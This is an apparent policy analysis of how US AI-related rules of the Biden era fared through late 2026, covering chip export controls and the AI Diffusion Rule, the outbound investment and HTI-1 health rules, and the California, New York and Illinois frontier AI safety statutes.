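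Concern about China is the strongest explanation for the survival of the licence requirement. In May 2025 Steptoe predicted that strict controls would persist because of AI's potential to disrupt economic and military power, and they did. But people who shared this concern could still disagree about which chips were dangerous, as the H20 and H200 reversals show. The requirement also gave Trump something to bargain with. Without it, he could not have offered China access to the H200 or demanded a share of the proceeds. A government can therefore keep a control partly because it intends to sell exemptions from it, which should give little reassurance to people who support the control for safety reasons.

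Pressure from Congress is a weaker explanation for why the controls survived 2025. That year Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a chip export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Congress pushed harder in 2026, and by July its members were trying to add three export control measures to the next defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the required leaders to agree.

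One of the three measures would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Warren, a Democrat, backs all three measures, and the ban's lead sponsor, Jim Banks, is a Republican. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December. The prospect of tougher oversight may help explain why BIS tightened its rules in November, but it came too late to explain why the controls had survived until then.

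## The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 to November 2026

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 outlasted the Biden administration, but the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS built on them in that administration's final days, never bound anyone in practice. BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It took effect that day, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. The published text is 48,602 words long and amended ten parts of the export regulations.

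### Three tiers and a worldwide licence

The Diffusion Rule extended the existing licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Its exceptions restored most of the access that this requirement restricted, to a degree that depended on the buyer's country.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
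|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | Almost unlimited, through a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization |
| Middle tier | More than 120, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Singapore | Capped |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia and others | Effectively closed |

A university or small company in the middle tier could use the Low Processing Performance exception for small orders. It covered up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H200 chips at 15,832 TPP each. An exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H200s), according to a summary on JD Supra.

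Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. A government could raise its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States.

The biggest builders could also have BIS vet them once, after which they could equip data centres without a licence for each shipment. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of it in the United States. Companies based in the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which allowed them the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Companies with either status had to meet security and reporting conditions.

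The rule also controlled AI models directly. BIS created an entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Sending such weights to most countries would have required a licence, and a companion provision covered some weights that companies produced abroad using American chip technology. This was the part of the rule closest to AI safety regulation in the ordinary sense, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

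Jenner & Block describe the rule's aims as limiting adversaries' access to the inputs for advanced AI and keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The caps on how many chips countries such as Poland could buy followed from the second aim, since a control aimed only at China would not have needed them.

### Compliance dates after the inauguration

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication. GAO notes that some provisions, including some of the security conditions for authorised data centres, had a later compliance date of 15 January 2026. The comment period also closed on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

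The delay was reasonable because companies had to work out which tier each customer belonged to, and BIS had to set up a system for counting chips against national caps. But it put the main deadline almost four months into Trump's term. When he took office on 20 January 2025, no company held an authorisation under the new system or had built its sales around one, so his administration could drop the rule without taking anything away from anyone.

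An immediate deadline would not have solved this, because companies cannot invest much in a rule in one week. BIS would have needed to finish the rule about a year earlier for regulated companies to defend it. Designing the tiers, caps and two kinds of data-centre status took time, which probably made that harder.

### Complexity as a reason for removal

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. BIS called the rule overly complex and said the tiers had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and export risks. BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, which Kharon interpreted as focusing more narrowly on China.

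Nvidia had criticised the rule on the day BIS released it, complaining that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. The European Commission objected the same day because only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 favoured allies. Gayed (2026), who welcomes the repeal in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, argues that the caps pushed allied governments into talks with non-US chip suppliers.

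The rule had defenders, though fewer of them had money at stake. The AI developer Anthropic publicly supported it in April 2025 and asked BIS to tighten the small-orders exception, so that middle-tier buyers could get fewer chips without a licence. Supporters saw the caps as a way to stop Chinese companies from buying or renting chips in third countries that faced no controls.

Complexity seems to have mattered less to the decision than the caps themselves. A one-page rule capping Nvidia's sales in more than 120 countries would have angered the same company and the same governments. Complaining about the rule's length let opponents attack it without defending unlimited exports. But the complexity did lose the rule some support, because a middle-tier country had to follow caps, exceptions and two kinds of company status to find out what it could buy, and few governments will use their influence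 to defend a system like that.

### Eighteen months in the code

BIS had said it would formalise the rescission in the Federal Register, but it took 18 months to do so. When GAO reviewed the matter at Senator Warren's request, the Commerce Department said it had only "initiated" a rescission and that the framework would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rulemaking was complete, according to the GAO decision reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026) from the Senate's record for 18 May 2026.

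GAO accepted this, so Congress could not yet review the rescission. But Pillsbury reports that GAO treated the instruction not to enforce as a separate decision and found that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The department had not submitted it to Congress. In principle, senators could therefore have tried to cancel the instruction, which would have left the Diffusion Rule in place without it. Trump could have vetoed any such resolution, so the finding gave the rule's supporters little more than an argument.

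The first attempt to replace the Diffusion Rule failed inside the government. BIS published plans to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework. According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News, BIS sent OIRA a final rule on 26 February 2026 (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026) and withdrew it on 13 March. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a cut-down version that officials might show to industry in September.

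Meanwhile the old rule remained in the published regulations. A copy on CustomsMobile, checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still included the requirement that authorised companies from allied countries place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries. A company that exceeded a national cap in 2025 was breaking a rule that was still law, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff worried in November 2025 that another BIS rule, on affiliates of blacklisted companies, might likewise "continue to lurk deep within the inner reaches" of the regulations.

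Along with the Biden administration's new policies, the Diffusion Rule restated some older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster say it was unclear after May 2025 whether those parts were still valid. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the rule had moved the requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but only for the most powerful chips. Exporters could therefore find a clear requirement for the weaker chips and a doubtful one for the strongest.

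BIS settled the matter with guidance in May 2026, but that guidance needed clarification. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered computers and other products containing the chips.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

The government released the replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on publication on 19 November. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule, and BIS used its statutory exemption to skip prior comment. In a break with usual practice, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). They took over the writing after a draft by the officials who knew the export regulations best had been withdrawn.

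| Provision | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for advanced chips | Worldwide | Earlier country groups, plus five more countries |
| Country tiers and national caps | Added | Removed |
| Exception for close allies | Added | Removed |
| Exception for small orders | Added | Removed |
| Data-centre authorisations with geographic limits | Expanded | Removed |
| Control on model weights (4E091) | Added | Removed |
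| Exception for chip manufacturing | Added | Kept |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips | Added | Kept |
| Licence for supplying remote computing to Chinese companies | None | Added |

The removals were thorough, and Gayed lists them section by section. For model weights alone, BIS deleted the 4E091 entry, the provision on weights produced abroad, the licence requirement, a warning sign in its compliance guidance and even the definition of "model weights". The 2025 and 2026 rules each amend ten parts of the export regulations, nine of them the same. Some of the 2026 edits add new controls, but the overlap suggests how widely BIS had spread the old rule through the regulations.

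Two of the nine rows were Biden additions that the new administration kept, and Morrison Foerster call their survival "a major development". The first is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies that design, make, package or test chips send them to one another without a licence for each shipment. It remains useful because the 2026 rule requires licences for Malaysia, where many companies package and test chips.

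The second is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. This matters for AI chips because Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's. Until 2025 the advanced-chip rule covered only certain destinations, and the Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide. The Trump administration probably kept the extension because its own new control applies to data centres in any country and would not cover many foreign-made chips without it.

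### The new controls

The 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might pass chips on to China. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is American are exempt if the exporter files reports. The first monthly reporting deadline is 1 December, according to Gayed.

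All five countries were in Biden's middle tier, but the Biden rule also limited how much American cloud companies could build there. The Trump rule favours those companies over their foreign competitors. It also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and BIS warned that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. The United States therefore still ranks countries by how far it trusts them with chips, but the list is shorter and officials can change it more easily.

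The other main addition covers computing that Chinese companies rent. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally use, in foreign data centres, chips they could not have bought. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case.

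The control is harder to avoid because it adds up computing across data centres that work together as one system, applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, and still covers chips built into foreign-made products. Recommendation systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

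### Twelve million TPP in chips

The threshold converts into chips by simple division. For Nvidia's H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore give Chinese companies access to up to 757 H200s without exceeding the threshold. Operators usually install H200s in servers of eight, so this is about 95 servers. For AMD's MI325X, which scores 20,800, the maximum is 576 chips. Newer Blackwell chips score higher, so fewer of them would reach the threshold.

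That is small next to what developers use for the most advanced models. In 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H200s running constantly at peak speed would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in 4E091, the deleted control on model weights. Actual training would take longer because chips run well below peak speed. So the limit applies to clusters far too small to train a model that 4E091 would have covered.

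The small-orders exception in the Diffusion Rule had let an ordinary middle-tier buyer acquire 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice the new limit. The two limits apply to different buyers, since the exception was never meant for Chinese-owned companies. But the policy did change, from generous limits for most of the world in the 2025 rule to a low limit for a few countries' companies in the 2026 rule.

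Companies reacted within days. Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that GPU Mart, a chip seller, said the rule had set off a surge in Nvidia B300 sales. A seller's account is weak evidence about a market, and the main deadline has not arrived. Still, the Diffusion Rule never got far enough to make anyone sell chips.

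The new rule is not obviously the "much simpler" one BIS promised. The version first released was 132 pages long (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), though part of that deals with removing the old rule. A Polish or Swiss buyer has much less to worry about than before, but a data-centre operator in Singapore now has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and add up how much computing power each group of them can access across linked sites.

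### What lasted, on each level

The text of the Diffusion Rule lasted 22 months, and two of its provisions remain. Complexity may have contributed to the delay, because officials who wanted to remove only "portions" of the rule had to decide which ones. But BIS suspended its affiliates rule in less than six weeks, so it can move quickly when it wants to. Once BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the administration had little reason to hurry. The failed draft of March 2026 also suggests disagreement over the replacement, which could have delayed even a much simpler repeal. No new president took office during the extra months the rule stayed in the code. If one had, the delay would have mattered, because the new administration could have begun enforcing the rule without writing a new one.

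BIS wrote in November 2026 that the rule "has never been enforced". Formally repealing it took a long text and 18 months, but officials needed only a press release to keep it from being enforced, and the rule's length did not prevent this.

The substance of the Biden rule partly survived. Morgan Lewis (2026) observes that the Trump administration applied many of the rule's security and customer-checking requirements case by case. When the administration authorised chips for some Middle Eastern countries, it promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements", although those countries would not have had access to the highest level of computing power under the Biden rule. Many of the conditions therefore outlasted the caps they were attached to. Concern that China might get chips through third countries also persisted, and the Trump rule went further than Biden's on rented computing.

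BIS did not replace the control on model weights, even with a narrower version or a higher threshold. This is the most important loss for the wider claim about AI safety rules, because the weights provision had no group behind it comparable to the Republicans who supported the chip provisions to contain China. When the 2026 rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised its limits on chips for closing export control loopholes, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

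The case partly fits the prediction that a successor keeps the provisions it values. The administration kept the exception for manufacturers and the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips, both of which served its own policy. But the kludge model assumes that a government cannot remove provisions this selectively, and BIS did so in November 2026. The collateral damage came earlier, when non-enforcement cast doubt on the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries, and officials repaired that one provision instead of restoring the whole rule.

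A day later, on 16 January 2025, BIS published another interim final rule, for the factories that make and package advanced chips. The rule requires them to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, which is easier if BIS has approved the chip's designer. It is also highly technical, with separate categories for "approved" and "authorized" designers, and the Trump administration kept it. In April 2026 BIS gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval, and the November rule tightened the presumption for designers in countries that need licences for AI chips.

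The same agency issued both rules in the same week and the same legal form, and both could be repealed by the same quick methods. The foundry rule mainly constrained Chinese chip designers and the factories that might serve them, while the Diffusion Rule limited Nvidia's sales to more than 120 countries, many of them friendly. The foundry rule was also narrower, so the comparison is imperfect. But if technical detail had protected these rules, the longer and more intricate one should have fared better.

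## What happened to other AI-related rules of the Biden years

The AI Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule came from BIS, which can rewrite export controls without first taking public comments. Other AI-related rules of the Biden years went through notice and comment. Six rules and proposals were in place or pending when Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

Four of these rules were final. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data limits transfers of Americans' personal data to China and five other countries, partly because their governments could analyse it with AI. The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles bans certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software in cars, including software for automated driving.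 HTI-1, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), requires developers of certified medical-record software to describe the predictive tools they supply with it.

The other two were BIS proposals. One would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to report quarterly on their work and safety measures. The other would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

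| Rule | Date | Form and stage on 20 January 2025 | Length in the Federal Register | Technical content | Industry position | Aim shared by both parties? | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment (Treasury) | October 2024 | Final rule, in force | More than 50 pages | Computing thresholds and intended uses for AI models | Worried about compliance costs | Yes | In force; Treasury has proposed a stricter version |
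| Bulk sensitive data (Justice) | January 2025 | Final rule, not yet in effect | More than 100 pages | Separate thresholds for each kind of data | Wanted narrower coverage and more time | Yes | Apparently in force |
| Connected vehicles (Commerce) | January 2025 | Final rule, not yet in effect | More than 50 pages | Communication systems and automated driving software | Carmakers seek permission for particular models | Yes | In force; Congress may go further |
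| Predictive health tools, HTI-1 (HHS) | December 2023 | Final rule, in force | More than 200 pages | 31 facts about each tool, plus risk management | Software vendors wanted lighter rules | Probably not | AI requirements end on 28 December |
| Reports by AI developers (BIS) | September 2024 | Proposal | Fewer than 10 pages | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Little support | No | Never finished |
| Identifying cloud customers (BIS) | January 2024 | Proposal | Fewer than 50 pages | Identity checks and reports on foreign model training | Strong opposition | Partly; it began with a Trump order | Apparently never finished |

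### An investment rule that Trump tightened

Biden restricted outbound investment by executive order in August 2023. Treasury released the detailed regulation on 28 October 2024, about a week before the election, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule requires American investors to research a Chinese company before buying into it, keep records, and notify Treasury of some deals, and it prohibits others.

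The AI provisions are as technical as those in the chip controls. Treasury prohibits investment in a Chinese company developing a model that takes more than 10^25 computing operations to train, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify Treasury if the model takes more than 10^23. The rule also covers models of any size intended for certain purposes, such as military use. *Most AI National Security Regs Likely To Remain in Place* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, November 2024) described the coverage as potentially broad because it included AI for cybersecurity and for controlling robots.

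None of this detail would have stopped Trump from removing the rule. He could have revoked the order it was based on and ended the national emergency which that order declared. Congress could also have cancelled the rule, because Treasury had issued it during the lookback period. Investors had been complying with it for less than three weeks, so they had little reason to defend it.

Trump left Biden's investment order off his list of revocations and moved toward tighter restrictions. On his first day back in office, he told the Treasury Secretary in a trade policy memorandum to determine whether the investment rule had "sufficient controls to address national security threats". In a later memorandum on investment policy, the administration said it would explore "new or expanded restrictions" on investment in Chinese AI, as Steptoe reported early in the term.

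Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The statute extends it to more technologies and more countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). On 22 October 2026, Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the statute, and it is taking comments until 7 December.

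The old rule's technical detail helped at this stage. The US Treasury's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reuses definitions and concepts from the existing regulations where the statute allows. That presumably saved work, and it lets investors keep some of the procedures they have already built. But Trump and Congress had already decided to keep the policy.

The computing thresholds may not last. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), Treasury's proposal would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. That would make the thresholds largely unnecessary. Treasury calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the ban would also apply to ordinary AI companies. If Treasury finishes the proposal in this form, the rule will pursue the same aim more strictly, but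 without the most technical part of its AI provisions.

The administration also accepted a heavier compliance burden here, although BIS had cited excessive complexity as a reason for dropping the Diffusion Rule. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal would require "more substantial compliance programs". Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* contrasts the broad prohibitions with the laissez-faire approach of much of Trump's second term, and attributes them to the high stakes of competition with China.

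### A health rule that its own agency cut back

Hospitals use predictive tools, many of them based on AI, to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis or is likely to be readmitted. These tools often come with medical records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies that software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

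ONC released its HTI-1 rule on 13 December 2023, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*. From January 2025, it required developers of certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about AI in medicine, lists the main ones, including who built and funded the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels.

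HTI-1 had nearly every feature that should protect a rule under the complexity claim. It was the longest of the six, full of specialised content, and a final rule based on a statute. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that ONC's definition of predictive tools was consistent with Biden's AI order, but the rule did not depend on that order. ONC finished it seven months before the lookback period began. By the inauguration, vendors had already had to build the features it required.

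The repeal began with Trump's general deregulation orders in early 2025, which directed agencies to look for rules to cut. In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revising seven more. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to the agency's page for the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

Most commenters on the model cards wanted to keep them, according to Nonalgorithmic, but ONC finalised the change on 26 October 2026. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, though some commenters had said that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. ONC also argued that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule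 against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic says that many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

ONC could make all of these arguments without judging the 31 items one by one. It argued that few clinicians read the cards, so it did not have to show that hospitals can do without information about a tool's training data. A later government can use this kind of argument against almost any disclosure rule, and longer disclosures are probably easier to attack because fewer people will finish reading them.

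Entanglement did not protect the model cards either. They were a separable part of one certification criterion, so ONC removed them and kept the rest. In the preamble to its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC describes its long-standing aim as running the programme "in the least burdensome manner that supports an administration's policy goals". This suggests that it expected its requirements to change with those goals.

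ONC was more cautious elsewhere. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final version as significantly scaled back. It removes 14 criteria instead of 34, and ONC postponed its proposed changes to the rules on information blocking, which stop companies from obstructing the exchange of health data. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of medical-record software, was pleased that ONC had dropped or deferred proposals the association had raised concerns about. ONC may therefore have given more weight to the vendors' objections than to those of people who wanted the model cards, though it could have had other reasons for both decisions.

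Cost probably mattered as well. HHS expects the whole package to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Vendors had already paid to build the model card feature, but they would have had to keep paying to fill in a card for every new tool and update the old ones. The Volcker Rule's reporting duties also imposed recurring costs.

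The AI requirements end on 28 December 2026, after almost two years in force, nearly all of it under Trump. They will have lasted longer than the Diffusion Rule. Removing them required a proposal, a comment period and a reasoned final rule, which accounts for about ten months of that time. The same procedure would have protected much simpler requirements equally well.

Congress may also vote on cancelling the repeal, which would restore the model cards. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, dated 16 November 2026, is one of the reviews GAO writes for Congress when an agency issues a major rule. ONC finished the repeal late enough in the session for the new Congress to hold the vote in 2027, though Trump could veto the resolution.

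### Skadden's forecast

Just after the 2024 election, Egan and colleagues reviewed the Biden administration's AI rules on national security and predicted that Trump would leave most of them in place. They did not discuss HTI-1, which was outside their subject. Because they published their forecast before any of the outcomes, it is a useful check on explanations proposed afterwards.

They expected the outbound investment rule to last and thought Trump might add to it, and both happened. They also expected BIS to restrict foreign technology in AI-related supply chains, using a programme from Trump's first term. BIS published the connected vehicles rule under that programme on 16 January 2025.

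The vehicles rule gave Trump much the same opportunity as the Diffusion Rule, because companies did not have to comply until more than a year after the inauguration. Its first bans, on software, start with cars of the 2027 model year. Carmakers complained as the date approached. According to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), Ford and others were seeking permission in June 2026 to keep selling models they had sold in the United States for years, including Ford's Lincoln Nautilus, which is built in China.

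But the administration enforced the rule. *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) reported on 1 December that the rule was keeping several electric models out of the country. Congress was also considering legislation that would add limits on Chinese ownership, which could affect carmakers based elsewhere, as *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) explained in July. By 4 December, lawmakers from both parties had agreed on a bill that would phase in bans from January 2027, according to *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026). A late compliance date made the Diffusion Rule easy to drop, but it did not harm this rule, which the new government wanted.

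Egan and colleagues thought the Justice Department was unlikely to finish the data rule before the inauguration, but the department released the final text on 27 December 2024. They were right that the new administration would not change much. The rule sets a different threshold for each kind of data, such as more than 100 Americans for genomic data and more than 10,000 for financial data.

The rule took effect on 8 April 2025. Three days later Trump's Justice Department announced that until 8 July it would not prioritise civil enforcement against companies making good-faith efforts to comply. Unlike BIS's announcement about the Diffusion Rule a month later, this one had an end date and helped bring the rule into operation.

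The forecast listed the two BIS proposals as the rules most likely to change or stall. It cited the developer reporting rule's ties to Biden's AI order and cloud companies' strong objections to the cloud rule. The Commerce Department had expected to finish the cloud rule in December 2024 but apparently never did.

The cloud proposal's failure is harder to explain by party politics. It began with an executive order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, and Biden's AI order later extended it to AI training. The concern behind it also returned. American Action Forum's *AI Policy in Transition*, another forecast from around the time of the election, expected Trump to close gaps in the chip controls, including access to chips through the cloud. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing is aimed at that gap, though it does not require every cloud provider to verify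 its foreign customers. No official statement links the rule to the earlier proposal, so the connection is only a plausible reading.

Egan and colleagues based their predictions on support from both parties, concern about China, the legal basis of each rule and resistance from industry. They gave no weight to length or technical difficulty, and still correctly predicted the direction of every rule in the table that they covered. They did less well on export controls, which they expected to keep developing to address concerns about AI. They did not foresee that Trump would let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

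### Which column sorts the rules

All six rules have technical content, so that does not explain why three lasted and three did not. Industry's position explains little more, because companies wanted changes to nearly all of them.

Length looks like a better predictor, though it partly reflects how far a rule has got. Both documents under 50 pages failed and three of the four longer ones survived, so length sorts five of the six correctly. The stage column sorts the same five correctly, and the two measures overlap because an agency answers public comments in the preamble to a final rule, which makes it longer than a proposal. HTI-1, the longest document, is the exception on both measures.

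Support from both parties also correctly predicts the outcome for five of the six, with the cloud proposal as the exception. Four other BIS rules went through the same change of president and help to separate the two explanations: the October 2023 chip rule, the 2024 firearms rule, the Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule. All four were legally in force on 20 January 2025, so the stage column predicts that all would last, but BIS later removed most of the firearms and Diffusion rules. Stage therefore predicts seven of the ten outcomes correctly. Shared support predicts nine, if the Diffusion Rule's caps on friendly countries count as an aim that Republicans rejected.

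This count depends on judging which aims the parties shared, and judging that from what Trump later did would be circular. For the investment and data rules, the evidence predates the inauguration, because in November 2024 Egan and colleagues pointed to support from both parties or expected little change. Republican senators had objected to the Diffusion Rule before BIS dropped it. The judgement is weakest for HTI-1, because few politicians had taken a position on model cards and the main evidence that Republicans did not share the aim is that their administration abandoned it. Without HTI-1, shared support still sorts eight of nine correctly, and stage sorts seven.

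Sorting the rules by subject gives almost the same result as sorting them by party support, so it is difficult to say which of the two matters. All three survivors in the table restrict dealings with China. Steptoe observed in early 2025 that the administration associated "AI safety" with censorship and political bias but promised to strengthen national security rules on AI. Of the rules that did not survive, the two that dealt with domestic risks from AI systems, HTI-1 and the developer reporting proposal, are the closest to what people usually mean by AI safety regulation.

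Complexity is also hard to separate from legal form and subject. None of the six is a short, simple final rule, so they cannot show whether such a rule with support from both parties would have lasted as long as the investment rule. Rules about China also tend to be technical because they must define the chips, models or data they restrict. Someone who looked only at the surviving rules could easily conclude that they lasted because of these definitions, when the reason was concern about China.

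These cases also come from a single change of president. Trump kept two rules based on Biden's executive orders because he agreed with their aims, but a later president might disagree. The investment limits are now backed by a statute, but the data rule still depends on an order that any president can revoke.

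## AI safety requirements written into statute

Repealing a statute takes a new law, which normally needs a majority in both chambers and the signature of the president or governor. Congress has not passed a general safety law for advanced AI, so the best test cases are three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Technical detail protects a statute less than it protects a regulation, because a legislature, unlike an agency, does not have to address the evidence behind a requirement before repealing it. California's legislature could repeal SB 53 in one sentence. The difficulty of finding the votes for repeal protects the law, and that difficulty is much the same for a short statute as for a long one.

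### Duties and penalties in the three states

All three laws cover developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report on new models before release and tell the state about serious incidents.

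| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | Not in the final version | Yes |
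| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A first violation would cost a developer that just meets the revenue threshold for "large" at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The share would be much smaller for the leading developers, which earn many times that threshold.

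Illinois added the most demanding duty, an independent audit. The auditor must know frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

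Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. This overlap gives each law's requirements some protection against repeal, because if California repealed SB 53, the largest developers would still have to write frameworks for New York and Illinois.

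### Who writes the technical detail

The statutes contain few technical requirements. California's law sets the computing threshold, the revenue test and the deadlines, and it defines catastrophic risk to cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves each developer to decide, in its own framework, which tests to run, what result should stop a release and how well to guard its model weights.

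According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies. The state therefore lets developers design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and checks what they claim.

SB 53 makes the framework binding, because a large developer that breaks its own commitments can face a penalty. The developer can rewrite those commitments, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore weaken its safety commitments without any change in the statute or the government. Illinois's audits would not prevent this, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements and does not choose the company's standards.

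New York leaves more to an agency. Its final act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A governor could use these powers to weaken or strengthen the act without asking the legislature.

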